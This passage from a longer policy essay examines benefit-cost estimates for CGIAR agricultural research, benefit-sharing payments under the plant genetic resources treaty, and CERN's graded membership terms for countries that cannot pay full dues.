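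The median ratio was 9.5 for CGIAR and 8.3 for national research. The CGIAR estimates ranged from 0.6 to 230, and the largest pulled the mean up to 26.3, so the median better represents the typical estimate. It is less useful for judging the return on CGIAR's whole budget because it gives small and large projects equal weight.

The studies also differed in their crops, methods and evaluators. A regression that adjusted for these differences predicted a ratio of 12.0 for CGIAR (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 15.8) and 9.9 for national research. When Alston and colleagues left out the highest fifth of the estimates, the prediction for CGIAR fell to 6.7. They concluded that the ratio was around 10 and generally between 5 and 15. The intervals reflect scatter among the published estimates, but not the possibility that most of them are too high.

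The Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, an advocacy organisation, commissioned the work, and the short version is titled *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (2020). The three economists later published their assessment in an academic journal under the title *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (2022). The full report is more careful than its publicity and contains most of the information a critic would need.

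### Dividing the credit

Many crop varieties pass through both a CGIAR centre and a national breeding programme, so economists have to decide how much of the benefit to attribute to each. Suppose a wheat variety is worth $100 million to farmers, and a centre spent $10 million on it. The centre's return is 10 to 1 if it gets all the credit, 5 to 1 if it gets half and 2.5 to 1 if it gets a quarter.

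Giving CGIAR full credit is hard to defend because it ignores the cost of the national breeders' work. If they also spent $10 million, the two organisations together earned $5 for every $1 they spent.

The share can be based on the variety's pedigree, the record of its parents and who crossed them. Alston and colleagues describe a 1993 study of wheat that did this. In it, Derek Byerlee and Piedad Moya gave CIMMYT 85% of the credit for a variety from one of its own crosses, because about 85% of the breeding expense comes before the final stages of selection. If a national breeder had made the cross using a CIMMYT parent, CIMMYT got 50%. On $10 million of spending, the $100 million variety would return 8.5 to 1 in the first case and 5 to 1 in the second. Across all the wheat they studied, CIMMYT's share was 49%.

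Other economists have simply doubled the centre's costs to allow for its partners, which amounts to giving it half the credit.

A pedigree rule is better than a guess because anybody can check the breeding records, but a parent's share of the pedigree may differ greatly from its share of the value. For example, a local wheat might be one of a variety's two parents and supply the only gene that protects it from a new rust. The variety would be worth very little without that gene, and perhaps also without the high yield that came from the other parent. If both were indispensable, each breeder could truthfully claim to have caused the whole $100 million, and the claims would add up to $200 million, so any division of the credit is partly a convention.

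### Studying the winners

Evaluators may also prefer to study projects they already know succeeded. If ten projects cost $1 million each, and one earns $50 million while the others earn nothing, the portfolio returns 5 to 1. An economist who studies only the success will report 50 to 1.

Published estimates of the returns to CGIAR research may favour successes. For each dollar of annual spending, economists have produced about nine times as many estimates for CGIAR as for national research in developing countries, yet only 22% of the CGIAR estimates cover a whole institution or programme. Collecting every published study does not rule out this bias, because there may be no published studies of the failures.

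Alston and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which the economist David Raitzer had used in 2003. They took nine very successful projects, mostly new varieties of crops such as rice, wheat and cassava, and compared their benefits with the cost of CGIAR as a whole, including its failed projects. They estimated benefits of $1,783 billion up to 2020, in 2016 dollars, against CGIAR costs of $59.7 billion up to 2010. The table shows the benefit-cost ratios when CGIAR is given different shares of the credit.

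| | All the credit | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of the six centres involved | 40.1 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Costs of all CGIAR centres | 29.9 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| Costs of all centres, without the largest study | 10.2 | 5.1 | 2.6 |

The right-hand column is the most reasonable. It assumes that half the benefit came from things other than public research, such as extra fertiliser, and splits the rest equally between CGIAR and national institutes. Even that may give CGIAR too much credit, because national institutes in developing countries spent about 43 times as much as CGIAR over the period, though their spending covered much more than these crops.

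The first two rows come from Alston and colleagues. The last row excludes one study, of rice in South and South-East Asia, which accounts for about two-thirds of the $1,783 billion. That understates CGIAR's return because it counts the cost of breeding the rice but not the benefits. But it shows how much the result depends on one crop in one region. Raitzer's own results ranged from 1.94 under his most cautious assumptions to 17.26 under his least cautious.

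A third check started from the total value of productivity growth in developing countries' agriculture. Crediting half of that value to public research gives a benefit-cost ratio of 9.6 for CGIAR and national institutes combined. The half is again an assumption, and crediting a quarter would reduce the ratio to 4.8. The check also adds little to the case for CGIAR in particular, because CGIAR's spending is only about 2% of the combined cost.

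There is strong evidence that CGIAR's research paid for itself, since the benefit-cost ratio stays above 1 under quite severe assumptions, but weaker evidence that its benefits were ten times its costs.

### A world without the centres

A pedigree shows who bred a variety, but not what farmers would have grown without it. National institutes would have bred some of the missing varieties themselves. Suppose the $100 million variety benefits farmers equally in each of 30 years, and a national institute would have produced an equally good one ten years later. The centre then deserves credit only for the first ten years. At a 5% discount rate, those years account for about half of the variety's total value, so the centre's return falls from 10 to 5.

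Whether ten years is a reasonable guess depends on how good the national programmes were. India's national rice programme made no more than a few dozen crosses a year in about 1960, according to *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021). IRRI, the rice centre, averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early period. India would probably have caught up eventually, but it was far behind.

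CGIAR and national research have similar returns. If both earn about 10 to 1, a donor might have done just as much good by funding national institutes instead. Alston and colleagues reply that the two kinds of research complement each other, and that most estimates for CGIAR cover work done jointly with national institutes. Without the CGIAR centres' breeding lines, the national institutes would have had less to adapt, and their returns might have been lower.

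Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin (2001) made the best-known attempt to work out what the centres added. They documented more than 8,000 modern varieties of eleven crops from 1965 to 1998 and established what proportion came directly or indirectly from the international centres. They then compared actual productivity, food prices and child nutrition with a model's predictions for other circumstances.

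*Green Revolution Counterfactuals* (Evenson, Rosegrant and colleagues, 2006) reports two simulations for the years 1970 to 2000. One froze crop breeding in developing countries at its 1970 level to measure the value of all the breeding. The other assumed that the international centres had never been built, which isolates what they contributed. The loss should be smaller in the second simulation because national breeders could still have achieved something by themselves. The modeller has to assume how much, since no one observed what they would have done without the centres.

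Evenson and Gollin concluded in their 2003 summary in *Science*, *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, that modern varieties had greatly increased production, though unevenly. Consumers generally gained because food became cheaper. Farmers gained only if their costs fell by more than the price did. If the price of wheat falls from $200 to $160 a tonne, a farmer whose new variety cuts his costs from $150 to $100 a tonne makes $60 a tonne instead of $50. His neighbour on dry land, where the new variety does badly, still has costs of $150 and now makes $10. A benefit-cost ratio adds up gains and losses like these, so it can be high even when many farmers end up poorer.

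Breeding was also only one source of the growth. The international agricultural assessment IAASTD took regional figures from Evenson and Gollin's work. In Latin America, improved varieties accounted for 36% of the growth in yields, and other inputs for 64%. Anyone who credited breeding with all of it would have exaggerated the benefit nearly threefold. In sub-Saharan Africa, varieties accounted for more than all of the growth in yields, since the contribution of other inputs was negative, but there was little growth to account for. About 88% of the extra production came from using more land, and only 11% from higher yields. (IAASTD presents the 11% as the rise in yields and the 88% as the increase in land. They are almost certainly shares of the growth in production, because they add up to about 100%, as do the corresponding figures for Latin America.)

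Gollin and colleagues estimated the effect of the new varieties without a simulation. The international centres released their first high-yielding varieties of rice and wheat to developing countries in 1965 and of maize soon after, but most other crops had no such varieties until the late 1970s or the 1980s. Within each country, the economists compared crops that already had new varieties with crops that did not, including nine minor ones, such as quinoa and taro, that breeders had largely neglected. Bad weather or a tractor subsidy would affect a country's other crops too, so comparing crops in the same country and year removes most of the influence of such factors.

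Before the first release, yields of the two groups moved together. Ten years after it, yields of the crops with new varieties were 9% higher on average than those of the other group, and after 40 years they were 75% higher. Gollin and colleagues combined the results for each crop with data on what 90 developing countries grew in the early 1960s, and estimated that the new varieties raised food crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010, excluding any gains from farmers switching to the improved crops.

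They then estimated the effect on incomes by comparing countries that had depended heavily on the early crops with countries that had not. Delaying the new varieties by ten years would have reduced income per person in 2010 by $1,273, or 17%, and by $392 in the least developed countries. The total loss by 2010 would have been about $83 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The effect is large partly because higher yields allowed workers to leave farming for more productive jobs. About a fifth of the gain came from a fall in birth rates, which left more people of working age for each child.

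The yield estimates are more convincing than the income estimates. A country has many crops to compare but only one national income, so the income estimates rely on comparing different countries. Many of the countries that grew rice and wheat were in Asia, where export industries also began to grow quickly after the 1960s. Gollin and colleagues tested whether these countries were already diverging from the others before 1965, but that test cannot rule out the effect of something else that began at about the same time. An earlier version of the paper, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2018), estimated that each extra 10 percentage points of land under the new varieties raised income per person by about 15%. At that rate, going from none of the land to half of it would double a country's income per person.

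Their estimates also cover the whole Green Revolution, the spread of these varieties from the 1960s, and not only the centres' part in it. Still, if national breeders would have needed about ten more years to achieve the same thing, the cost of a ten-year delay is roughly what the centres were worth. (Gollin chaired CGIAR's panel on impact assessment when the 2018 version came out, a connection that both versions disclose.)

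The advocacy group IATP argues that the Green Revolution was not a primary cause of the fall in hunger, and that correlation does not prove causation. Gollin and colleagues' comparison of release dates largely answers this objection for yields, but less so for hunger, which also depends on whether poor people can afford the food.

### Pollution and newer research

Critics also object that the ratios omit environmental costs. The new wheat and rice varieties had short, stiff stems, so they could carry heavy grain when given large doses of fertiliser that would have made older, taller varieties fall over. This encouraged farmers to use more fertiliser, and they do not pay for the damage when the excess runs off into rivers.

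Evenson and Gollin answered that it was unclear how else developing countries could have fed their growing populations with less environmental damage, as Mantell (2003) reported for the news site SciDev.Net. This is a fair challenge to anyone who opposes the new varieties altogether, but estimates of the returns should still include the damage. Gollin and colleagues reply more convincingly that higher yields tended to reduce the amount of land in agriculture. If so, the estimates should also count the forest and grassland that farmers left alone as a benefit.

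Neither reply gives the size of the damage. If the centre gets full credit for the $100 million variety, the variety would have to cause $90 million of damage to bring the centre's return down to 1. If the centre is assigned a quarter of both the benefit and the damage, $60 million of damage would be enough. The environmental objection is therefore stronger if CGIAR's share is small.

The ratios also provide little evidence about CGIAR's newer work. Of the 203 estimates, 188 are for crops. Only five are for natural resource management, with a median of 2.9, and one is for livestock. The nine for policy research range from 1 to 144, which is too wide to be of much use.

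The Food Security Leadership Council and Crawford Fund think that work outside the centres' core mission has had limited impact, which suits their argument that the centres should concentrate on farm productivity. But the benefits of this newer work are harder to measure. A better fishing rule is harder to trace than a new seed variety, and its benefits may have no market price. A lack of estimates therefore isn't evidence of failure, but a donor can't use the tenfold return on crop research as evidence that research on fishing rules will pay as well.

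### Which variety is in the field

All the crop estimates depend on knowing how much land farmers plant with each variety. According to the Food Security Leadership Council and Crawford Fund, crop technologies developed with CGIAR centres now cover 221 million hectares and are worth $47 billion a year, or about $213 per hectare. If the true area were 10% smaller and the gain per hectare the same, the benefit would be $4.7 billion a year lower.

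Traditional adoption surveys rely on farmers or local experts to identify the varieties being grown. But farmers save seed, swap it and rename it, so they often do not know which variety they have. More recent studies compare DNA from leaves or grain collected in the field with DNA from known varieties.

This can change the estimated benefit in two ways. Suppose 100 farmers have a hectare each, and an improved variety yields an extra tonne per hectare. In a survey, 40 farmers say they grow it, but DNA tests find it in only 30 of their fields, and also in 25 of the other 60. The survey therefore puts adoption at 40% when it is 55%.

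The survey also understates the variety's yield advantage. The variety is in three-quarters of the fields in the "improved" group and 42% of those in the other group, so the difference in average yield is only about a third of a tonne per hectare. Multiplying that by 40 hectares gives a benefit of 13 tonnes, when the true benefit is 55. In other cases the error goes the other way, for instance when a dealer sells farmers something else as an improved variety. DNA identification shows which pedigree to look up, though it can't settle who deserves credit for the variety.

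### Crops and scientific capacity

The benefits in these calculations come almost entirely from harvests. Alston and colleagues note that CGIAR has also trained thousands of scientists and technicians, and that the available measures do not capture the value of this training. They guess that about half of CGIAR's spending since 1971 went on research. The rest includes training, help for national institutes and overheads. If the tenfold return applies only to the research half, the return on the whole budget is 5 to 1, with the training valued at nothing.

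A high return therefore doesn't show that a country can do its own research. Malawi's groundnut from ICRISAT would count as a success in these calculations, although Malawi would struggle to replace it.

Pedigree rules can make a centre look worse when it succeeds in building scientific capacity. Suppose a new wheat variety is worth $100 million to the country that releases it. Under Byerlee and Moya's rule, CIMMYT gets credit for $85 million if the variety is a CIMMYT line released unchanged, and $50 million if a national breeder crossed a CIMMYT line with a local one. If that breeder trained at CIMMYT and later produces an equally valuable wheat entirely from her own country's lines, CIMMYT gets no credit, even though its training helped the country breed wheat without it.

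## Shared seed collections: CGIAR genebanks and the plant treaty

A modern wheat descends from varieties that farmers in many countries selected over centuries, and sometimes from wild grasses. Genebanks keep samples of these in case a breeder needs them. CGIAR's genebanks will send a sample to almost anyone who accepts a standard contract. Under that contract, companies that profit from the seed are supposed to pay something back, but so far they have paid very little.

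### What a genebank does

CGIAR's largest collections are IRRI's 127,867 samples of rice and CIMMYT's 122,543 of wheat. Staff dry and chill the seeds, periodically test whether they still germinate, and grow a fresh crop when too few do. Breeders propagate potatoes, cassava and bananas from pieces of the plant, so genebanks keep these crops as plantlets in glass tubes and, increasingly, as frozen tissue. Some stock is always too old or too scarce to send. CGIAR counted 643,440 samples ready for dispatch, about 89% of those it may legally distribute.

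This work costs money every year, whether or not anybody asks for the seed. Between 2019 and 2024, CIMMYT decided to stop maintaining about 36,300 samples, mostly barley from a breeding programme that had ended long before. It offered them to other organisations, but none offered to take them. The Crop Trust, a fund that donors set up to support genebanks permanently, provides some of the money for upkeep. Its *Annual Report 2025* values the endowment at $398 million.

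CGIAR keeps copies of most of its seed samples in a second genebank and in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic. The vault's staff may not open depositors' boxes. At the end of 2024 the vault held 1,331,458 samples from 123 depositors, according to NordGen, the Nordic genebank that operates it.

ICARDA, CGIAR's centre for dry areas, lost access to its main genebank near Aleppo during Syria's civil war. In 2015 it withdrew about 38,000 backup samples from the Svalbard seed vault, the first withdrawal anyone had made, and it made two more in 2017 and 2019. It grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, rebuilt its working collections there, and sent fresh copies back to the vault. A depositor can withdraw only what it put in, so each genebank has a good reason to store its own copies in the vault.

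### Who receives the seed

CGIAR's genebanks sent out 96,590 samples in 2021, two-thirds of them to recipients outside CGIAR, in 91 countries (CGIAR's *Genebank Platform*). The number passed 200,000 in 2023, but only because IRRI gave its own breeders more than 114,000 samples for a pilot study that uses AI to look for useful traits. The international genebanks, including CGIAR's, distributed more than 80,000 samples in 2024 (Crop Trust's *Annual Report 2024*) and more than 73,000 in 2025.

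| Recipients outside CGIAR, 2019–2023 | Share of genebank samples |
|---|---|
| Universities and advanced research institutes | 46% |
| National research organisations and genebanks | 34% |
| Private companies | 9% |
| Farmers, farmers' organisations and NGOs | 9% |
| Others | 2% |

The companies' share fell from 15% in 2020 to 4% in 2023.

CGIAR's breeders send out even more samples than its genebanks do, mostly as nurseries of improved lines for national breeders to test. Between January 2007 and August 2025, the breeders and genebanks together distributed about 6.1 million samples, more than half of them from CIMMYT. About 80% went to developing countries and countries moving from planned to market economies.

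### From custom to contract

For most of the twentieth century, breeders customarily mailed each other seed on request. In 1983 governments at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a non-binding undertaking that treated plant genetic resources as a heritage of mankind, to be available without restriction. Many developing countries came to see this as one-sided because their farmers had developed much of the material, yet companies in rich countries could use it without charge to breed varieties that they then protected and sold.

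The Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments adopted in 1992, recognised each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources. A government could now require foreign users to ask permission and agree terms. This is workable for a medicinal plant that grows in one country, but it works badly for wheat. A single wheat variety may have dozens of ancestors from many countries, and a breeder can't negotiate with a dozen governments before making a cross that will probably fail.

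The convention's rules on access did not cover seed that genebanks had collected before it took effect. In 1994 CGIAR's centres signed agreements with FAO to hold their collections in trust for the international community. They promised not to claim ownership of the samples or seek intellectual property rights over them, and to share them only with people who accepted the same condition.

In 2001, FAO's members adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which made a similar arrangement between states and came into force in 2004. The states kept their sovereign rights but used them to put certain crops into a common pool, the Multilateral System. Its list covers 35 groups of food crops and 29 forage plants. Eleven CGIAR centres brought their collections under the treaty in 2006. Groundnuts and soybeans are not on the list, but CGIAR's centres distribute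 their holdings of both under the same contract.

### What the contract requires

Every provider, including the large German genebank IPK, uses the same contract, the *Standard Material Transfer Agreement*. The provider sends the seed free or for a small handling charge. Recipients may use it for research, breeding and training in food and agriculture, but not to develop drugs or industrial chemicals. They may not claim rights that stop others from getting the same seed from the pool. Recipients who store the seed must make it available to others, and anyone they pass it to must accept the same contract.

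A breeder who uses material from the shared collections owes payment only if she sells a variety that contains it and restricts other breeders from using that variety in research and breeding. A patent or a clause in a sales contract can impose this restriction. Ordinary plant breeders' rights usually don't trigger payment, because in most countries they stop competitors from selling a variety but allow them to cross it with others.

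If payment is due, the rate is 1.1% of sales less 30%, which comes to $770,000 for a restricted variety with annual sales of $100 million. If the company lets other breeders use the variety, the contract encourages payment but doesn't require it.

A company can instead pay 0.5% of all its seed sales in that crop for ten years, whether or not it restricts its varieties. If the $100 million variety is its only wheat, it pays $500,000 and saves $270,000. If it also sells $200 million of other wheat seed, it pays $1.5 million. This option is cheaper only if the company's other wheat sales are below $54 million, so it has little appeal for a large firm with many varieties.

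A company owes the standard rate only if it closes off the variety it develops. If it leaves the variety open to competitors, it doesn't owe the charge, however much it has gained from the pool. The principle is sensible, since other breeders can work with an open variety. But the charge has a weakness as a way of raising money, because a company can avoid it by doing what the treaty's supporters would like it to do.

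### What users have paid

The payments go into a Benefit-sharing Fund, which pays for projects on seeds and breeding in developing countries. By FAO's count, the fund had received $36.85 million by 16 May 2025, of which users of the pool had supplied $824,680, or about 2%. Only six users had paid anything. One of them, the Dutch vegetable seed company Nunhems, had paid $732,301, nearly nine-tenths of the users' total, and another had paid $218.

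Users have paid $824,680 under the contract, which is what one company would owe at the standard rate on a year's sales of about $107 million. That is less than a tenth of the $8.7 million that the fund's recent rounds of projects have averaged. Voluntary donations have been larger, with $21.6 million from Norway and Italy together and $1.4 million from seed industry associations.

FAO's accounts don't show why the payments are so low. Part of the reason is that breeding can take ten years. But the contract had been in use for about 18 years by 2025, so payments should have been higher by then if many sales required them.

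The terms of the contract probably matter more. They exempt both varieties open to other breeders and crops sold as commodities. Most of the benefit of better seed comes as a larger harvest, which the charge does not cover. A 0.77% charge on the $47 billion a year in benefits that CGIAR's supporters claim for its crop technologies would raise about $360 million. But the fund can collect only on sales of restricted seed, which are a small part of the total, and few of the people who ask CGIAR for samples sell seed.

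Enforcement is also weak. The treaty provides for access without requiring individual samples to be tracked, and companies themselves report the sales on which they owe payment. FAO can demand information and start a dispute on the treaty's behalf, but it first has to suspect that a variety contains material from the pool.

### Twelve years of negotiation, and Lima

In 2013 the treaty's governing body, which includes all the parties, set up a working group to increase the payments. The group's negotiations collapsed in 2019 and resumed in 2022. After 14 meetings, the parties tried to conclude them in Lima in November 2025. *Summary of the Eleventh Session of the Governing Body* (Tsioumani, Muzurakis and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened in detail.

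Most developing countries wanted every user to take out a subscription, which would bring in money early and predictably and remove the need to trace seed into particular products. Many developed countries wanted to keep the option of paying for single samples, arguing that this made the pool more attractive to users. If companies can choose, those that expect to owe nothing will avoid the subscription. But if they must subscribe, some will use their own collections or get seed elsewhere, and the fund will get nothing from them either.

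The regions' proposed rates sometimes differed by a factor of ten.

Developed countries also wanted to extend the list to all plant genetic resources for food and agriculture. They argued that a larger pool would attract more users and therefore more payments. Developing countries had already shared their main crops and had seen almost no money from users, so they were reluctant to share the rest based on that prediction. The working group tried adding crops gradually and allowing countries generous exemptions, but neither produced an agreement.

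On the last evening the session's chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed that the parties adopt a new contract immediately and settle the payment rates at their next session. Developing countries refused to accept a contract without the rates, in a text that had reached them late and only in English. *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025), a report for the campaign group Third World Network, says the proposal "clearly favoured developed countries". The United States and several European countries supported the proposal as a route to a full agreement at the next session, and the Americans said they had no mandate to continue unless the parties adopted the contract.

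The treaty's parties decide by consensus, so the proposal failed and the 2006 contract remains in use. Down To Earth's *The Lima standoff and the rise of “biodiversity cartels”* reports that the session formally deferred the decisions to its next meeting. Tsioumani and colleagues say instead that it only took note of the chair's text, with no further talks arranged. They doubt that another week would have helped, and after 12 years that seems right.

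### Taking the sequence without the seed

The talks ended in 2019 mainly because of a dispute over digital sequence information. The term has no agreed definition, but it mainly means data on the order of the chemical letters in DNA.

Suppose a genebank reads the DNA of an old barley from Ethiopia and publishes the result in an open database. A company finds a gene there that protects against mildew, and edits its own barley to carry the same sequence. The company never received a seed from the genebank, so it never signed the contract. The contract covers varieties that contain "genetic parts or components" of a sample, but the company can argue that it used only information. If it patents the new barley and sells $100 million of it, the fund may get nothing. The company would have owed the fund $770,000 on the same sales if it had crossed in the gene from a genebank seed.

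Developing countries want the contract to require payment for such uses. Some developed countries reply that sequence data are outside the treaty and that payment should be voluntary. In Lima, the African and Near Eastern groups asked genebanks to publish sequences only with the explicit consent of the country that provided the seed, until the parties settle the matter. This would protect those countries' bargaining position but slow down breeders in poor countries who have the equipment to use the same databases.

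CGIAR has an interest in keeping sequence data open. Halewood, Lopez Noriega and colleagues (2025) claim in *The 16th Conference of the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity* that CGIAR's lobbying kept provisions harmful to agricultural research out of the convention's rules on this data.

Those rules leave the databases open and ask companies that profit from them to contribute voluntarily to a new Cali Fund. The suggested contribution is a percentage of profits or 0.1% of revenue. Kreiken, who works at the Dutch national genebank and advised the Dutch delegation, reports in *Terugblik CGN-deelname aan VN-biodiversiteitstop (COP17)* that a few start-ups have paid but the large companies on which the fund depends have not. He writes that companies are waiting for more legal certainty and that some think the rates are out of proportion to their use of the data.

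The convention's members met in Yerevan in October 2026 and put off many of the main questions until 2028, but they allowed the fund to issue certificates to companies that pay at the current rates. Since non-payers can't get a certificate, offering one might work better than appealing to conscience, though its value depends on whether governments or customers ever ask to see it.

### What membership is worth

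The treaty had 155 parties at the time of the Lima session. Ukraine was due to become the 156th in August 2026, according to Інше ТВ's *Україна передасть першу тисячу зразків насіння зернових і кормових культур* (2026), which quotes the economy ministry. The ministry expects membership to give Ukrainian breeders access to the world's plant resources and to protect a national collection that has lost material in the war.

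But a country gets much of this without joining. The contract doesn't require the recipient's government to be a party to the treaty, and CGIAR's genebanks operate on the principle that they must share any legally available sample as soon as possible after a request. In November 2025, months before Ukraine was due to join, the treaty's secretary reported emergency support for threatened collections there. In the inequality set out earlier, *b₀* is close to *b*, so access to the pool gives a government almost no reason to accept a burdensome duty in return.

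So many states have joined anyway probably because the treaty requires little of them. Contributions to its administrative budget follow an indicative scale that nobody enforces, and only 64% of the parties pay. Tanzania, speaking for the African group, opposed making the contributions compulsory.

The parties could try to close the pool to states and companies that don't pay. This would hurt breeders in poor countries, who receive most of the seed. CGIAR also couldn't recall the 6.1 million samples it has already sent out, just as a developer can't recall an open-weight AI model. In Lima, the developing countries' bargaining power came from the crops they had not yet put into the pool.

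## Graded membership: CERN and countries that cannot pay in full

Several plans propose a "CERN for AI". CERN is much closer to a club good than CGIAR's seed collections are, because it can refuse a physicist future time on its accelerators. Still, it charges countries very different amounts and admits many physicists whose governments pay no dues.

### What full members get

CERN's members pay annual dues in proportion to their national income. CERN's *Member States' Contributions* lists total dues of 1,232 million Swiss francs (CHF) for 2026, including 251.9 million from Germany and 2.1 million from Estonia. Each member has one vote in the Council, so Germany and Estonia have equal weight when a simple majority decides. The Finance Committee, which advises the Council, also counts members' shares of the dues when it votes. To recommend CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization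 for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), it needed a majority of members, together paying at least 51% of the dues. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5%, so they could not quite have blocked the recommendation on their own.

Members also expect jobs for their citizens and contracts for their firms. CERN calculates a "return coefficient" for each country by dividing its firms' share of CERN's purchases by the country's share of the budget. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes a score of 1 or more for supplies as "well balanced", and only seven of the 25 full members reached it for the year from March 2026. The seven include France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory. Norway and Israel scored below 0.4, according to CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. Norway pays about 2.5% of the dues, so its firms won less than 1% of the purchases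 counted in the coefficient.

CERN tries to correct these imbalances, partly through hiring. The share of new staff from poorly balanced countries rose from 21% in 2024 to 38% in 2025.

### The terms of associate membership

In June 2010 CERN's Council opened membership to states anywhere in the world and created a cheaper associate status, as CERN Courier's *CERN Council opens the door to greater integration* (2010) reported. A state can remain an associate indefinitely or use the status as a step towards full membership.

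CERN doesn't admit every country that is willing to pay. Tsesmelis (2017), in *CERN’s Enlargement Policy*, lists the criteria. An applicant needs a solid base in particle physics, sufficiently developed industry, and a government that will support basic research for a long time. Both sides also have to benefit. (Emmanuel Tsesmelis ran CERN's relations with associates and non-members.)

Cyprus's 2025 agreement with CERN sets out the standard terms. An associate member pays at least 10% of what it would owe as a full member, and never less than a minimum that the Council set at CHF 1 million in 2019 and has since raised in line with CERN's costs. Its delegates may attend Council meetings, except closed ones, and may speak but not vote. Its citizens can apply only for fixed-term staff posts, and its firms can bid for CERN contracts.

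The total value of those posts and contracts should not exceed the country's dues for the year. As the total approaches this ceiling, CERN can stop considering the country's firms for new contracts and its citizens for new jobs until the total falls. Full members have no such ceiling, so one whose firms compete well can get back more than it pays.

About every five years, an associate member gives CERN a file on its physics and its funding, and a task force visits to check it. The Council can end the country's associate status if it no longer meets the criteria or seriously breaches its obligations under the agreement.

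The 10% rate gives large countries a big discount. India owes CHF 18.9 million for 2026. If that is a tenth of its full dues, full membership would cost about CHF 189 million, slightly more than Britain pays. But the minimum contribution removes much of the discount for small countries. Latvia, whose economy is about the size of Estonia's, pays CHF 1.07 million as an associate member, just over half of what Estonia pays as a full member with a vote.

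A still smaller economy would get no discount. Rwanda's is roughly a third the size of Estonia's, so as a full member it would owe perhaps CHF 700,000. As an associate it would pay at least CHF 1 million. The minimum presumably covers the cost of dealing with another government, but it makes associate membership more expensive than full membership for the countries that most need a reduction.

The associates outside Europe are all middle-income or richer countries, and none is in Africa. The table includes Türkiye, which lies partly in Europe. Users are visiting scientists, whom CERN counts by the country of their home institute.

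| | Associate since | Dues for 2026 (CHF million) | Users at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 2015 | 5.4 | 129 |
| Pakistan | 2015 | 2.0 | 30 |
| India | 2017 | 18.9 | 145 |
| Brazil | 2024 | 11.0 | 135 |
| Chile | signed in 2025 | not yet on the scale | 45 |

The user counts come from Tsesmelis (2024), in *CERN International Relations Update*. Chile was still ratifying its agreement when CERN wrote its report on 2025, but CERN now lists it as an associate. (Israel, also outside Europe, has been a full member since 2014.)

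CERN's associate members, including the European ones, together owe about CHF 44 million for 2026, or 3.6% of what the full members owe. CERN could manage without this money, so it probably admits associates for scientific and diplomatic reasons.

### Pakistan's account

Pakistan owes CERN CHF 2,009,400 for 2026. If that is the minimum tenth of full dues, full membership would cost it about CHF 20 million a year, between what Romania and Denmark pay. It would then be saving about CHF 18 million a year by giving up a vote, permanent posts for its citizens and the chance to win contracts worth more than it pays in.

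Under the ceiling, CERN can spend up to about CHF 2 million a year on Pakistani staff and suppliers combined, so each additional Pakistani it hires reduces what it can buy from Pakistani firms. For example, if CERN employs five Pakistanis in posts that cost CHF 150,000 a year each, those posts use CHF 750,000, and Pakistani firms can win no more than about CHF 1.26 million in contracts.

CERN's list for 2026 marks Pakistan as having reached its ceiling. If that is right, Pakistan gets back roughly what it pays in the form of wages and orders. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because the same list also includes Pakistan, with an unexplained mark, among the poorly balanced countries for services on the CERN site. Pakistan was also not among the three associates that reached their ceilings in 2025 (Croatia, Lithuania and Ukraine).

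India has done less well. It joined at CHF 11.5 million a year, and an Indian official told The Hindu at the time that the most significant outcome was that Indian industry could bid for contracts to supply sophisticated equipment. Its dues have since risen by 64%, and CERN classes it as poorly balanced for both supplies and services. It has won some work, including a share of a group of software contracts that CERN singled out as a success in 2025.

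An associate can therefore expect at best to break even on jobs and orders. Pakistani physicists could work on CERN's experiments without associate status, as Chinese physicists do, so *b₀* in the inequality set out earlier already includes most of the science. Taking part in the research is worth far more than CHF 2 million a year to a country that could never build an accelerator like CERN's. The dues add some income, at most equal to the dues themselves, and benefits that are harder to price. For instance, a firm may learn to meet exacting specifications, and a delegation may hear of plans early enough to prepare for them.

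Pakistan's foreign ministry, quoted by Arab News after a five-day visit by CERN's reviewers, says the benefits have been significant. The ministry would be expected to say this because it has to justify the dues, but Pakistan has also kept paying them for more than ten years.

### What countries outside the club can use

At the end of 2023, 2,007 of CERN's users came from institutes in the United States, more than from any full member, and 414 came from institutes in China. Neither country pays annual dues, though agencies in non-member states help pay for the experiments.

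CERN has tried to charge more to countries that use it heavily. In 2019, a Council working group recommended that CERN negotiate with these countries for a "fair share" of the laboratory's running costs (Tsesmelis 2019, *News from CERN International Relations*). The Council also decided that a country could be an observer for the next phase of the LHC, CERN's largest accelerator, only if it contributed at least CHF 25 million to it. The United States and Japan have that status. Buchanan's theory of clubs would predict this pressure, since an extra user costs little until outsiders fill a large part of the laboratory.

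For everyone else, the usual link is a cooperation agreement, a general framework for working together. CERN has about 50 of these, but signing one doesn't guarantee that any physicists will come. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Honduras, Mongolia, Nepal and Paraguay all had agreements in 2024, but none had an institute with a user at CERN at the end of 2023. Nigeria had two users and Madagascar had one, though neither country had an agreement.

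African institutes supplied 112 of CERN's 12,370 users, less than 1%, and 61 of those were from South Africa. Rwanda, which hosts one of the ICTP's partner institutes, had none. Formal access does little for a country with no group that can join an experiment, and CERN leaves it to the country to create one.

Students can come without such a group. CERN's summer programme took 331 undergraduates in 2025 from member states, associate members and other countries. About 300 interns came for short stays, and the theory department, the part of CERN most like the ICTP, paid for 775 short visits. These totals include people from rich member states, so they greatly overstate what developing countries received.

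CERN also runs national and international courses for schoolteachers, and helps bring advanced teaching to other regions. A Latin American school for young particle physicists met in Ecuador in 2015, Mexico in 2017 and Argentina in 2019. A similar school for Asia, Europe and the Pacific has met in India and Vietnam, among other places. The African School of Physics, which began in South Africa in 2010 with support from CERN and other laboratories, moves from country to country and teaches a wider range of physics. Travelling schools can reach students who would never get a place in Geneva, but they last only a few weeks and leave the students' universities no better equipped.

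### Capacity at home or places in Geneva

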